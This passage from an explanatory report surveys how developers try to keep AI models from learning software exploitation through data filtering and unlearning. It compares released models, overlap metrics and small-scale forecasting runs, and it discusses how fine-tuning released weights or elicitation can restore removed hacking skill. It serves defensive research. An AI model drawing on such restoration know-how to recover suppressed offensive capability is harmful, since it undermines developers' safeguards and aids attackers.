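The Indian Express also noted that nobody had independently verified the results. Moonshot has since published the weights, and outsiders have tested the model's general usefulness. Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions with agents turn out, put it first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. Its estimated improvement over an average model was 5.1%, compared with 0.9% for K3, and it made fewer mistakes when running commands. No independent measurement of its hacking skill seems to have appeared yet. Anyone with the weights can run such a test, and can also train the model on the missing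 cyber material. An attacker would care more about how much work that training takes than about the released model's score.

### Hy4 and the defensive half of security

Tencent tried to separate flaw-finding from exploitation more directly. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive uses, such as identifying flaws and helping to fix them. The Straits Times article of the same title lists what Tencent filtered out, including exploit development, penetration testing and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

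Like Anthropic, Tencent keeps the search for flaws, holds back exploitation, and treats work on programs without source code as mainly useful to attackers. Anthropic can restore penetration testing for a customer it trusts, whereas Tencent or the customer would have to train it into the model. Tencent accepted in advance that holding back this skill would also hurt penetration testers, who are defenders.

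If flaw-finding and exploitation share most of their difficulty, Hy4 should either be better at exploitation than Tencent intended or worse at finding flaws than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can check this from Tencent's announcement. Sunil and Baptista report that the company's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software, and that Tencent promised to publish the weights later with a report on its safety testing. The specialists' finding could mean that the filter worked, that the model wasn't good enough to be dangerous even without it, or that the testing wasn't very thorough. Scores for finding, patching and exploiting flaws, with and without the filter, would show which explanation is right.

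Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to announce that they have reduced hacking skill. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI tools for attack, and the journalists Ding and Anderson link the recent releases of models with reduced hacking skill to this proposal. According to The Indian Express, the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restrict tools that help people find vulnerabilities. Anthropic and Tencent both treat finding vulnerabilities as defensive, but the draft would partly restrict it.

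Ding and Anderson also quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, who considers removing offensive material "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but says no current method can eliminate the risk completely. Li's assessment seems about right for Moonshot's result, though the effectiveness is still mostly a guess.

### Which parts of hacking come with coding

Models that learn to code appear to learn to find memory flaws in source code almost automatically. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at this without being deliberately trained for it, and Anthropic has stopped using CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, because the best models score at or near the maximum. One would expect this overlap because repairing and exploiting a flaw share steps. Models that are good at long tasks in general also seem to be able to get through poorly defended networks, although AISI's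 ranges support this better than CyScenarioBench does.

Models learn to take control of well-defended software later and less reliably. They don't seem to need deliberate training for it, given how much Opus 5 and the filtered K3.1 Pro improved on their predecessors. It's unclear how much such training adds. The difference in Moonshot's comparison was two tasks out of 21, which is too small to be certain about. Nobody has published separate scores for reverse engineering or penetration testing in a model trained without them, so we can't yet tell from Hy4 whether those skills also come with coding.

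However, two models that score about the same on a coding test can differ a lot in how well they exploit software. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 41.8% and 42.3% on Terminal-Bench, but 57.1% and 85.7% on Moonshot's exploit test. K3.1 Pro was more than 20 points ahead of both on Terminal-Bench and still scored slightly below DeepSeek's model on exploits. On another coding test, DeepSWE, the three models rank in the same order as on exploits, so how closely exploit skill follows coding skill depends partly on the kind of coding tested. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

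This evidence is about declining to teach a skill, which is a much weaker step than removing it. Every model here probably learned from broad collections of text and code that include security write-ups, so none of them shows what a model could do if it had never seen any. The releases therefore provide little evidence about the task reading, according to which no method could separate the two skills. But they are evidence against the idea that a developer can keep a strong coding model from learning to hack merely by not deliberately teaching it to.

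Moonshot is the only one of the three companies to have reported a matched pair of models, and it could learn much more from them with little extra effort. Testing both versions on finding and patching flaws would show how much the cuts reduce the model's usefulness to defenders, and a larger exploit test would show whether they hinder attackers at all.

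## How can overlap be measured in data and in a trained network?

Moonshot and Tencent had to decide what to cut before they could know how the cuts would affect the skills they wanted to keep. A developer in that position would like a score that predicts damage to those skills from what it already has, such as the training text and an existing network. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and most take little compute, but a score is often high or low for reasons that have little to do with the skills themselves.

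### Labels and documents

Before computing anything, a developer can check whether people agree about which documents belong to the restricted domain. Suppose two engineers each sort the same 100 bug reports into "exploitation" and "other". They agree on 20 exploitation reports and 60 others, and disagree about the remaining 20, ten in each direction. Each of them has put 30 reports under exploitation, so they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%, by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

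kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A low value suggests that many documents contain material from both domains, but vague instructions also produce a low value, even when the domains are easy to tell apart. A high value can be just as misleading, because annotators might all label a detailed exploit write-up as exploitation although half of it explains how the program works. Two classifiers trained on the same labels will also tend to agree, even where the labels are wrong.

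A single classifier's errors are harder to interpret. The hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was right about only 44% of the documents it flagged. That low figure could reflect heavy overlap, but it also depends on how rare hazardous documents are. For example, suppose a classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 documents in 10,000 are hazardous, about 92% of its flags are correct. If only 100 are hazardous, about 50% of its flags are correct, even though it is just as good at telling the two kinds apart.

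Other scores compare whole collections of documents. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Averaging the lists for a collection gives its centroid. The distance between two centroids, or the cosine of the angle between them, measures how similar the collections are. The cosine is 1 if the centroids point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, used an embedding model that produces 384 numbers per passage. They combined the centroid measures with others, such as passage length and vocabulary variety, to get 80 features for each pair of collections.

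A small distance between centroids means that the collections cover similar topics, but not necessarily that they require similar skills. A tutorial on exploiting a flaw and the code that fixes the flaw might get very different embeddings, even though writing either one requires understanding the flaw. Averaging also hides small areas of strong overlap. If 20 documents in a retain set of 1,000 are near-copies of forget documents, they will hardly move the retain centroid.

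### Distances between activations

Document scores are the same for every network trained on the documents, so researchers look at a particular network's activations to find out how much it mixes two domains. Wybitul and colleagues sampled 1,024 test examples for each pair of domains they compared and recorded the activations in the network's last layer. They averaged these over the words of each example and scaled the result to a length of one, which gave them one point per example. They then used three standard scores to measure how far apart the two domains' clouds of points were.

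The Variance Entanglement Score (VES) comes from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. It divides the spread within the clouds by the separation between them. Let m_F be the mean of the forget points f, m_R the mean of the retain points r, and m the mean of all points together:

VES = (average of ‖f − m_F‖² + average of ‖r − m_R‖²) ÷ ½(‖m_F − m‖² + ‖m_R − m‖²)

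A high score means more entanglement. Suppose that each example has only one activation, the forget points are 1 and 3, and the retain points are 5 and 7:

1. The forget mean is 2, the retain mean is 6 and the overall mean is 4.
2. Every point is 1 away from the mean of its own set, so the spread is 1 + 1 = 2.
3. Each set's mean is 2 away from the overall mean, so the separation is ½(4 + 4) = 4.
4. VES = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

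If the retain points are 2 and 4 instead, the spread is still 2. The means are now 2, 3 and 2.5, so the separation is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25 and the score rises to 8.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from the similarity between pairs of points. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ, called the bandwidth, sets how quickly it falls. The score is then:

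MMD² = average k within the forget set + average k within the retain set − 2 × average k between the sets

A higher MMD² means less overlap, the reverse of VES. With σ = 2, the average similarity within each of the example's sets is 0.80. When the retain points are 5 and 7, the average similarity between the sets is 0.22, so MMD² is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.44 = 1.16. When the retain points are 2 and 4, the similarity between the sets rises to 0.74 and MMD² falls to 0.12. Wybitul and colleagues used a version that leaves out each point's similarity to itself, and summed the results for five bandwidths.

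The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. In one dimension, this means sorting both sets, pairing the points in order and averaging the squared gaps. Moving 1 and 3 to 5 and 7 gives (4² + 4²) ÷ 2 = 16, and moving them to 2 and 4 gives 1. With many activations, one projects both clouds onto random directions, does the same calculation along each, and averages:

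SW² = average over directions of (average squared gap between paired projections)

Wybitul and colleagues used 512 directions. As with MMD, a high value means less overlap.

The last row of this table shows a case where the scores disagree.

| Forget points | Retain points | VES | MMD², σ = 2 | Sliced Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 5, 7 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 16 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 8 | 0.12 | 1 |
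| 4, 6 | 0, 10 | infinite | 1.16 | 16 |

In that row, the retain points lie on both sides of the forget points, so the two sets have the same mean and VES divides by zero. VES therefore gives the worst possible score to two sets that don't mix at all. This could easily happen in practice, because a retain set covering every other subject may well surround the restricted domain.

VES also rises when examples vary in ways unrelated to the two domains. Suppose every example in the first row gets a second activation, which is −3 for one point in each set and 3 for the other. The distance between the sets along the first activation doesn't change, but the score rises from 0.5 to 5.

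MMD depends on the bandwidth. Each point resembles only itself if the bandwidth is much too small, and all points look alike if it is much too large. Zhao and colleagues computed VES and MMD² for forget sets drawn from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. From the least to the most entangled set, VES quadrupled from 964 to 3,877, while MMD² fell by less than 0.1%, possibly because the bandwidth was unsuitable. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, MMD² fell by 45%.

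The sliced Wasserstein distance changes with the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 makes the distance 100 times as large without changing how the clouds overlap. Scaling every point to length one prevents this, but the distance still depends on the number of activations in the layer. If two otherwise identical clouds are a distance of 1 apart in a layer with 1,024 activations, the average squared gap in a random direction is about 1/1,024, so one can't directly compare distances from networks of different widths.

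The choice of layer also affects all three scores. Wybitul and colleagues measured the last of 16 layers, but they used RMU to change the fifth, sixth and seventh. Two domains might share a lot of structure in those earlier layers and still be well separated in the last one. Wybitul and colleagues also warn that scores for different pairs of domains aren't comparable, so they compared each pair only with the same pair in the ordinarily trained network.

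Unclear labels can affect these scores too. As the networks in that experiment became less mixed, biology moved away from medicine, chemistry and earth science only about two thirds as much as from the retain set. If articles on these neighbouring subjects contain unlabelled biology, as Wybitul and colleagues suspect, part of that closeness comes from how Wikipedia sorts its articles rather than how the networks store knowledge.

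### Gradients

Gradient ascent on the forget set moves the weights along the forget gradient g_F, the direction in which a small change increases the forget loss fastest. According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), the resulting change in loss on any other set is approximately

change in loss ≈ η × (g_F · g_D)

where η is the learning rate and g_D is the gradient on the other set. The dot product g_F · g_D multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine.

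Suppose a network has only two weights, the forget gradient is (3, 4) and the learning rate is 0.01. The loss on the forget set then rises by about 0.01 × (3² + 4²) = 0.25, and the effect on the retain set depends on the retain gradient:

| Retain gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 0.96 | +0.24 |
| (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −12 − 12 = −24 | −0.96 | −0.24 |

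A cosine near 1 means that this step damages the retain set almost as much as the forget set. But many papers define the forget gradient as the gradient of the quantity that unlearning minimises, which reverses the sign. *AIM* (2026) reports an average cosine of about −0.12 between forget and retain gradients in a model that handles images and text, and interprets the negative value as conflict. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) does the same, and reports a negative average cosine on WMDP for every method tested. Under the table's convention, these negative values would instead mean that forgetting improves the retained skills.

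Even a high cosine doesn't fix the amount of damage, because a developer needn't move the weights straight along the forget gradient. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out the best possible small step. Suppose the forget loss has to rise by at least Q and the step can be at most R long. Let g_⊥ be the part of the retain gradient at right angles to the forget gradient. Unless the two gradients point strongly in opposite directions, the smallest possible change in the retain loss is

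Q × (g_F · g_R) ÷ ‖g_F‖² − ‖g_⊥‖ × √(R² − Q² ÷ ‖g_F‖²)

The first term is the damage done by moving along the forget gradient, and the second is how much of it a sideways movement can undo. In the first row of the table, g_⊥ has length 1.4. If Q is 0.25 and R, the maximum step length, is 0.1, the smallest change is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12, half the damage that gradient ascent did. If R is 0.2, the result is about −0.03, so the damage disappears. Chen and colleagues call damage unavoidable when the cosine exceeds √(1 − Q² ÷ (R²‖g_F‖²)), which is 0.87 for the shorter step and 0.97 for the longer one. Whether damage is unavoidable therefore depends on the step length allowed, and the approximation gets worse as steps get longer.

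The gradients also change as the weights do. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the dot product rose during unlearning, so a measurement taken at the start can underestimate later damage. Measuring on the training data can also mislead. If a network has reached an exact minimum of its training loss, the gradients on all its training data sum to zero, so the forget and retain gradients must point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, whatever the two domains have in common. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, but measuring on new text from the same domains is safer.

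*Learning What to Forget* (2026) defines a token's retain conflict as the smallest amount of retained performance a developer must give up to bring the model's forget loss on that token to its target. This score doesn't depend on a single optimisation step, and it comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but computing it exactly would require fully optimising the network for every token.

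### Parameters, circuits and features

Another approach compares the parameters that matter most to each domain. Researchers often estimate a parameter's importance by averaging its squared gradient over many texts. They list the most important parameters for the forget set and for the retain set, then divide the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has 1,000 of a network's 100,000 parameters and 200 are on both, the overlap is 200 ÷ 1,800, or 0.11. Two random lists of this size would share about ten parameters, an overlap of about 0.005.

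The measured overlap depends on how long the lists are, and a parameter may be on both only because it helps with grammar. The importance estimates are also questionable, because in Michaud and colleagues' Python experiment they worked about as well as picking neurons at random. The overlap may also depend on which unlearning method the developer plans to use, since Qian and colleagues' lists differed greatly even between two closely related methods.

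Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, compare circuits, the sets of connections inside a network that contribute most to a particular answer. They first find examples that are easy to unlearn and examples that resist it, and extract a circuit for each group. For a new example, s_E is the similarity of its circuit to the easy one and s_H its similarity to the hard one. Its difficulty score is

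(1 − s_E) ÷ ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

An example with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.4 scores 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn. The score does not directly compare the example with the retain set, so an example might score high because the network memorised it thoroughly rather than because it shares structure with anything the developer wants to keep.

Sparse autoencoders let researchers measure overlap in terms that people can sometimes understand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time. One feature might respond to memory addresses and another to French. A researcher runs both sets of text through the original network and counts the features that are active on each. If exploit text activates 200 features, repair text activates 250, and 150 of these are the same, there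 are 300 distinct features and the overlap is 150 ÷ 300, or 0.5.

Some of those 150 features will respond to code or English in general, so the researcher should first exclude those that are active on unrelated text. The count also depends on the autoencoder. One with a larger dictionary may split a general feature for memory errors into separate features for attacking and repairing, which makes the two skills appear to share fewer features in the same network. A feature that is active on repair text may also play no part in the repair itself, so the researcher has to switch it off and see whether the model repairs fewer flaws.

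### Which scores have predicted damage

The early evidence for VES comes from image classifiers. Zhao and colleagues picked three forget sets with low, medium and high scores, each containing 3,000 of the 45,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. They compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. They subtracted the gap in accuracy between the two models from 1, separately for the forget, retain and test pictures, and multiplied the three results. The product is 1 if the two models have the same accuracy on all three sets.

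| Method | Low VES (310) | Medium VES (1,077) | High VES (1,612) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning at all | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Training on random labels | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Every method did worse when VES was higher, but so did the original model with no unlearning applied, so the original and retrained models evidently differed more on the high-VES forget sets. Memorisation may be the reason. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the average memorisation score, which measures how much a model's success on a picture depends on having trained on it, rose from 0.08 in the low-VES set to 0.39 in the high-VES set, and they found that memorised pictures are harder to unlearn. When they chose forget sets by memorisation instead, the most memorised set had the lowest VES of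 the three but was the hardest for most methods. VES therefore didn't explain the difficulty by itself, and three sets are too few for a meaningful correlation.

Later studies looked at individual examples. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* shows that when a simple regression model unlearns an example by gradient ascent, the extra error on a kept example, compared with retraining, is roughly proportional to the square of its dot product with the forgotten one. If all examples have length one, a kept example whose cosine with the forgotten one is 0.9 has about nine times as much extra error as one whose cosine is 0.3. Similarly, after a network that reads handwritten digits unlearned the digit 9, its accuracy fell most on the digits whose representations were closest to those of 9.

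Language models show a similar effect. *GONE* (2026) found that, after unlearning, the probability of the right answer differed by 10% between the quarter of kept facts most similar to the forgotten ones and the least similar quarter. *What Should LLMs Forget* uses this relationship by training more often on the kept examples closest to the forgotten ones during unlearning.

Su and colleagues ran the largest test of prediction in advance. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each, and unlearned every set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to copy an adjusted version of its own predictions. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice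 questions written from the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively.

To measure how selective a removal was, they divided the rise in log perplexity on another set by the rise on the forget set. If perplexity quadruples on the forget set and doubles on the other, the ratio is ln 2 ÷ ln 4 = 0.5. They then trained statistical models to predict this ratio from their 80 features and tested them on topics left out of training. Of the features that compare two sets, the distance between centroids had the strongest effect, and the other set suffered less damage when it was further from the forget set.

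The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual damage for Llama. A correlation of 1 means the predictions put the pairs of collections in exactly the right order.

| Unlearning method | Centroids only | All 80 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

These moderate correlations are good enough to decide which removals to check first. Su and colleagues also give much higher figures for what seems to be the same test, including 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models, and don't explain the difference. On one topic held out until the end, the best statistical model for each combination explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage, but the worst explained only 26%. Someone also has to carry out dozens of removals on the same network before the statistical model can predict the next one.

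Chen and colleagues report the highest correlations, 0.994 and 0.986, but these relate the gradient dot product to the share of pictures from other classes mixed into the forget set, not to damage. As that share grew, forgetting and retaining at once did become harder for their method and others. With Llama-2-7B, including paraphrases of the forget set in the retain set raised the dot product by about 50% and made unlearning harder, but this compares only two cases.

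Circuits also have some value for predicting how well unlearning will work. Cheng and colleagues used a circuit-based score to identify sets of facts that should be hard or easy to unlearn. When a hard set replaced the usual forget set of facts about invented authors, the average measure of forgetting across four unlearning methods fell from 57.8 to 43.7. Performance on retained facts also fell, from 66.7 to 64.3. With an easy set, both figures were higher than with the usual set, at 61.1 and 68.0. The score clearly predicts resistance to unlearning, but the difference in damage to retained facts was small.

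*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* also predicts, before unlearning, how a model will answer a question afterward, based on how closely the names in the question are connected in the source text. Its best statistical model scored 0.834, where 0.5 is chance. The study predicts which facts meant to be forgotten will leak, but not which kept facts unlearning will damage.

In most of these studies, damage correlates with closeness, but that doesn't establish that closeness causes it. Only Wybitul and colleagues changed how far apart two domains were in a network and then measured the damage. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for the three activation scores than a correlation would be, but six networks in two groups are too few to determine how much damage a given score predicts.

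### One network at a time

Scores taken from inside a network cannot establish that two tasks are inseparable. Wybitul and colleagues' six networks got different scores after training on the same articles. Exploitation and repair may be close together in a network because they require the same knowledge, or because nothing in the training favored separating them.

A high overlap score doesn't determine how much damage a removal must do, even in the network where it was measured. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* describes a way to avoid some of the damage near the forget set. A small second model learns from the nearest kept examples and supplies answers for the forgotten ones. These answers are more plausible than random labels, which push the model towards arbitrary answers. On CIFAR-100, this brought the unlearned model much closer to the retrained one, especially on the examples most similar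 to the forget set, even though the method did not change how close those examples were to the forget set in the original network.

A low score can understate the overlap between tasks. A network that stores flaw-finding twice, once for each task, would look well separated on every measure of its internals even though the tasks overlap.

Document scores don't depend on the target network, but they can't separate the two explanations either. They would have been identical for all six networks, even though removing biology damaged some more than others. An embedding model is also a trained network, and it may rate two texts as similar because of their style or subject even when they require quite different skills.

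Repeating a measurement in many networks trained in different ways would give better evidence. If exploitation and repair stayed close in all of them, even in networks trained to keep them apart, shared knowledge would become the more likely explanation, though an untried procedure might still separate them. But anyone willing to train that many networks can also remove the capability from them and measure the damage directly.

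## How can small training runs predict the cost of a removal?

Developers can't afford to train a large model several times to see which filter works best, but they can do this with small ones. If training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the smallest model in the scaling experiment by Roland and colleagues (50 million parameters) used about a ten-thousandth as much compute as the largest (5 billion). Skipping the small runs is risky because, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, a developer whose filtered model still has the unwanted capability has to adjust the data and pay for the training again.

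Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps separately, but apparently nobody has yet combined them to predict how much removing a model's exploitation skill would reduce its repair skill.

### From a domain to a list of tasks

"Cybersecurity" is too broad to measure, so the developer first lists specific tasks. A restricted task might be turning a browser crash into control over the machine. The desired tasks should be the ones closest to the restricted tasks, such as deciding which of 50 crashes to fix first. Experts then list the skills each task requires. A skill required for both restricted and desired tasks is capability overlap, and a filter that removes it will hurt defenders.

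Experts can be wrong about which skills a task needs, and benchmark scores offer a rough check. *Sloth* (2024) estimates how strongly each benchmark depends on a few underlying skills. If a patching benchmark and an exploitation benchmark both depend mainly on the same skill, the experts' lists probably understate the overlap. But researchers choose how many skills to look for and name them after seeing the estimates. Two different skills could also look like one because developers tend to improve both at once.

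The developer also needs separate test sets for restricted, adjacent and general material. The adjacent set should include the border region, which most of the filtering experiments counted as restricted or left out. People should label the test sets, because if the classifier that filters the training data also labels the tests, its mistakes will appear in both and hide some of the damage.

### Training with and without the data

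The runs themselves are simple:

1. Train a small model on all the data.
2. Train another without the text that a narrow filter removes. Put other text in its place so that both models see the same number of tokens.
3. Widen the filter in steps, for example from exploit code to vulnerability reports to ordinary bug reports, and train a new model at each width.
4. Measure each model's loss on the three test sets and compare it with the model trained on everything.
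5. Fine-tune each filtered model on a fixed share of the restricted text and record how much it regains.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds and at three or more model sizes, then extrapolate to the full size.

General performance needs a separate test even when the restricted text is a tiny part of the data. In Roland and colleagues' 400-million-parameter models, a perfect filter on four domains that made up 1% of the text gave a compute ratio of 0.92 on core text, compared with 0.99 for a filter that missed half of the restricted text. The researchers think the restricted papers probably helped the model with ordinary text.

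Small models seem to respond to changes in data much as larger ones do. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten collections of text and measured their losses on six test sets. The same collections generally helped on the same tests for models with 57 million parameters and models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were less reliable predictors on two question-answering tests. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections and found that ranking them using models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections was better for a model with a billion parameters about 80% of the time.

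These results are encouraging, but the studies mostly predict which data is better, while a developer planning a removal also wants to know how much damage the filter will do. Different collections of web text may also differ from each other far more than a collection differs from a copy with 1% of its text removed, and small differences are the easiest to get wrong.

Training settings can even reverse the ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, changed which of two versions of a dataset looked better. They explain this with an approximation for a single step:

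change in test loss ≈ −aη + bη²

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data's gradient lines up with the test data's, and b depends on how sharply the test loss curves. Suppose one dataset has a = 4 and b = 30, and another has a = 3 and b = 10. The first lowers the loss more at a learning rate of 0.01 (0.037 against 0.029), but the second lowers it more at 0.1 (0.2 against 0.1).

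One remedy is to train the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the results of a 125-million-parameter model and those of a carefully tuned billion-parameter model to above 0.95. A developer could use such runs to rank filters. But a model trained this slowly presumably learns much less, so estimating how much damage each filter does still requires runs with settings tuned separately for that filter.

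### Testing a model on a task it never trained for

Filtering runs measure how much the desired skills lose, while a transfer test measures how much of the restricted skill comes from the desired data. The developer trains a model on only general and desired data, then tests it on the restricted task. Any ability the model has on that task came from data the developer intends to keep, so filtering out the restricted text won't remove it.

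The test needs two other models for comparison, one trained on general data alone and one trained on everything. Otherwise, the developer might credit bug-fixing text with ability that comes from knowing English or Python. The share of the skill that transfers is:

transfer = (score with desired data − score with general data only) ÷ (score with all data − score with general data only)

As an invented example, the general model assigns the correct next step of an exploit a probability of 0.10, the model with added repair data assigns it 0.34, and the model with both repair and exploit data assigns it 0.50. Repair data alone raises the probability by 0.24, while repair and exploit data together raise it by 0.40, so the transfer is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6, or 60%.

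The developer should also run the test in reverse, training a model on general and restricted data and testing it on repair, because the results can be very different. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models learned something about viral proteins from other proteins but almost nothing about other proteins from viral ones, so filtering did little harm but left some of the capability. If the transfer went mainly the other way, a filter would remove the restricted skill well but damage the desired one. A symmetrical similarity score, such as the cosine between two collections, doesn't distinguish these cases.

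High transfer suggests that the tasks overlap, but it doesn't prove that they do, because another network that is equally good at repair might show less transfer.

### How far away is a missing skill?

A model may also have an ability that it doesn't show when asked. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden capabilities in many models, sometimes long after release. The amount of training needed to bring out a skill is therefore a better guide than a single test score, because the less training a model needs, the closer it already was to the skill.

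In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) measured this distance in parameters. They picked parameters of a pretrained model at random and trained only those. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. In a model with a billion parameters, 10,000 is 0.001%, far too few to hold much new knowledge. Donoway and colleagues suggest that the trained parameters mainly give access to knowledge the model already has.

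A developer can apply the same test to a filtered model. If training a hundred parameters restores most of the restricted skill, the filter has hardly removed it.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), Donoway and several of the same colleagues measure the distance in bits of information instead. For each training example, they record the model's loss on the correct answer just before the model trains on it. They add up these losses and subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

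EDL = (sum of losses before each update) − n × (finished model's test loss)

The result, excess description length (EDL), is the useful information the model absorbed from n examples. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 4 bits per answer and finish at 1 bit after 100 examples. One drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its EDL is 4 + 99 − 100 = 3 bits. The other improves steadily, with an average loss of 2.5 bits, so its EDL is 250 − 100 = 150 bits. Their scores before and after training would be identical, but the first probably had the skill already and the second had to learn it.

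Experiments support this interpretation. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Sometimes a few bits from one example are enough. The tests covered several model families and tasks such as arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether a model already had relevant knowledge.

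EDL can still mislead. Random answers teach a model nothing, so they give an EDL near zero even when the model has no hidden skill. A developer should therefore check that performance improved. Some of the early bits may only teach the model the format of the answers. A rule that matters in few examples also adds little to the total. In security, one rare trick may turn a crash into a working exploit, so the developer should also measure the decisive steps separately.

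The elicitation cost of a filtered model is related to e, the greatest resistance that any model with the desired skill could have, but doesn't equal it. A cleverer attacker might restore the restricted skill with less effort than the tester needed, and a better removal method might make the skill harder to restore.

### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 10 billion parameters and wants to limit its skill at writing exploits by filtering the training data. A narrow filter removes working exploits and guides to writing them. A medium filter also removes detailed vulnerability reports, and a wide filter removes all of that plus bug reports and crash analyses. The developer trains models of 100 million and 1 billion parameters with each filter and compares them with unfiltered models of the same size. The numbers in this table are invented.

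| Filter | Model size | Rise in restricted loss | Rise in adjacent loss | Rise in general loss | Adjacent loss per unit of restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 million | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.05 |
| Narrow | 1 billion | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 100 million | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 1 billion | 0.36 | 0.054 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Wide | 100 million | 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.004 | 0.32 |
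| Wide | 1 billion | 0.42 | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.40 |

The last column shows how much each filter damages nearby skills per unit of removal. This ratio is somewhat high for the wide filter, but it is much higher for the step from medium to wide. At 1 billion parameters, that step raises the restricted loss by another 0.06 and the adjacent loss by another 0.114, which is 1.9 units of damage per unit of removal. The ratio for the step from narrow to medium is only 0.29.

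To forecast the damage at 10 billion parameters, the developer could assume that each tenfold increase in size adds a fixed amount to the damage or that it multiplies the damage by a fixed factor. For the medium filter, the forecast rise in adjacent loss is 0.078 under the first assumption and 0.097 under the second. For the wide filter, it is 0.256 and 0.353. Two sizes aren't enough to tell which assumption is better, so the developer needs at least a third. If the adjacent loss varies by 0.01 between random seeds, the narrow filter's damage could be zero.

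Suppose the developer will accept a rise of 0.10 in adjacent loss. That rules out the wide filter, but the medium one is just within the limit. Elicitation helps to choose between the medium and narrow filters. Say the billion-parameter model with the narrow filter regains the unfiltered model's restricted loss after 2 million tokens of exploit text, compared with 40 million for the medium filter and 45 million for the wide one. The medium filter is then the best of the three, because the narrow one does little damage to adjacent skills but barely slows an attacker down, and the wide one does a lot of damage while adding little resistance beyond the medium filter's.

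### Removing, isolating or restricting a skill

If the small runs showed that even the wide filter did little damage to related skills, and that relearning the removed skill took a lot of text, the developer could remove the whole domain. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence for models with published weights. If only the first steps do little damage, as in the example, removing a narrower part makes sense.

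If a skill is valuable but only some users need it, the developer can put it in a module that can be switched off. The skill still overlaps with adjacent ones, so small runs should test whether switching the module off damages them. In experiments with children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. Compute ratios stayed at about 0.9 for topics that were switched on and between about 0.65 and 0.74 for those switched off. They could also turn a module up gradually, which restored its capability without changing performance on core data. A company can publish the weights without the module and still offer the full model to approved users.

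If the transfer test shows that training on the desired data alone produces nearly all of the restricted skill, neither a filter nor a module will help much. Someone then has to control who uses the skill and for what.

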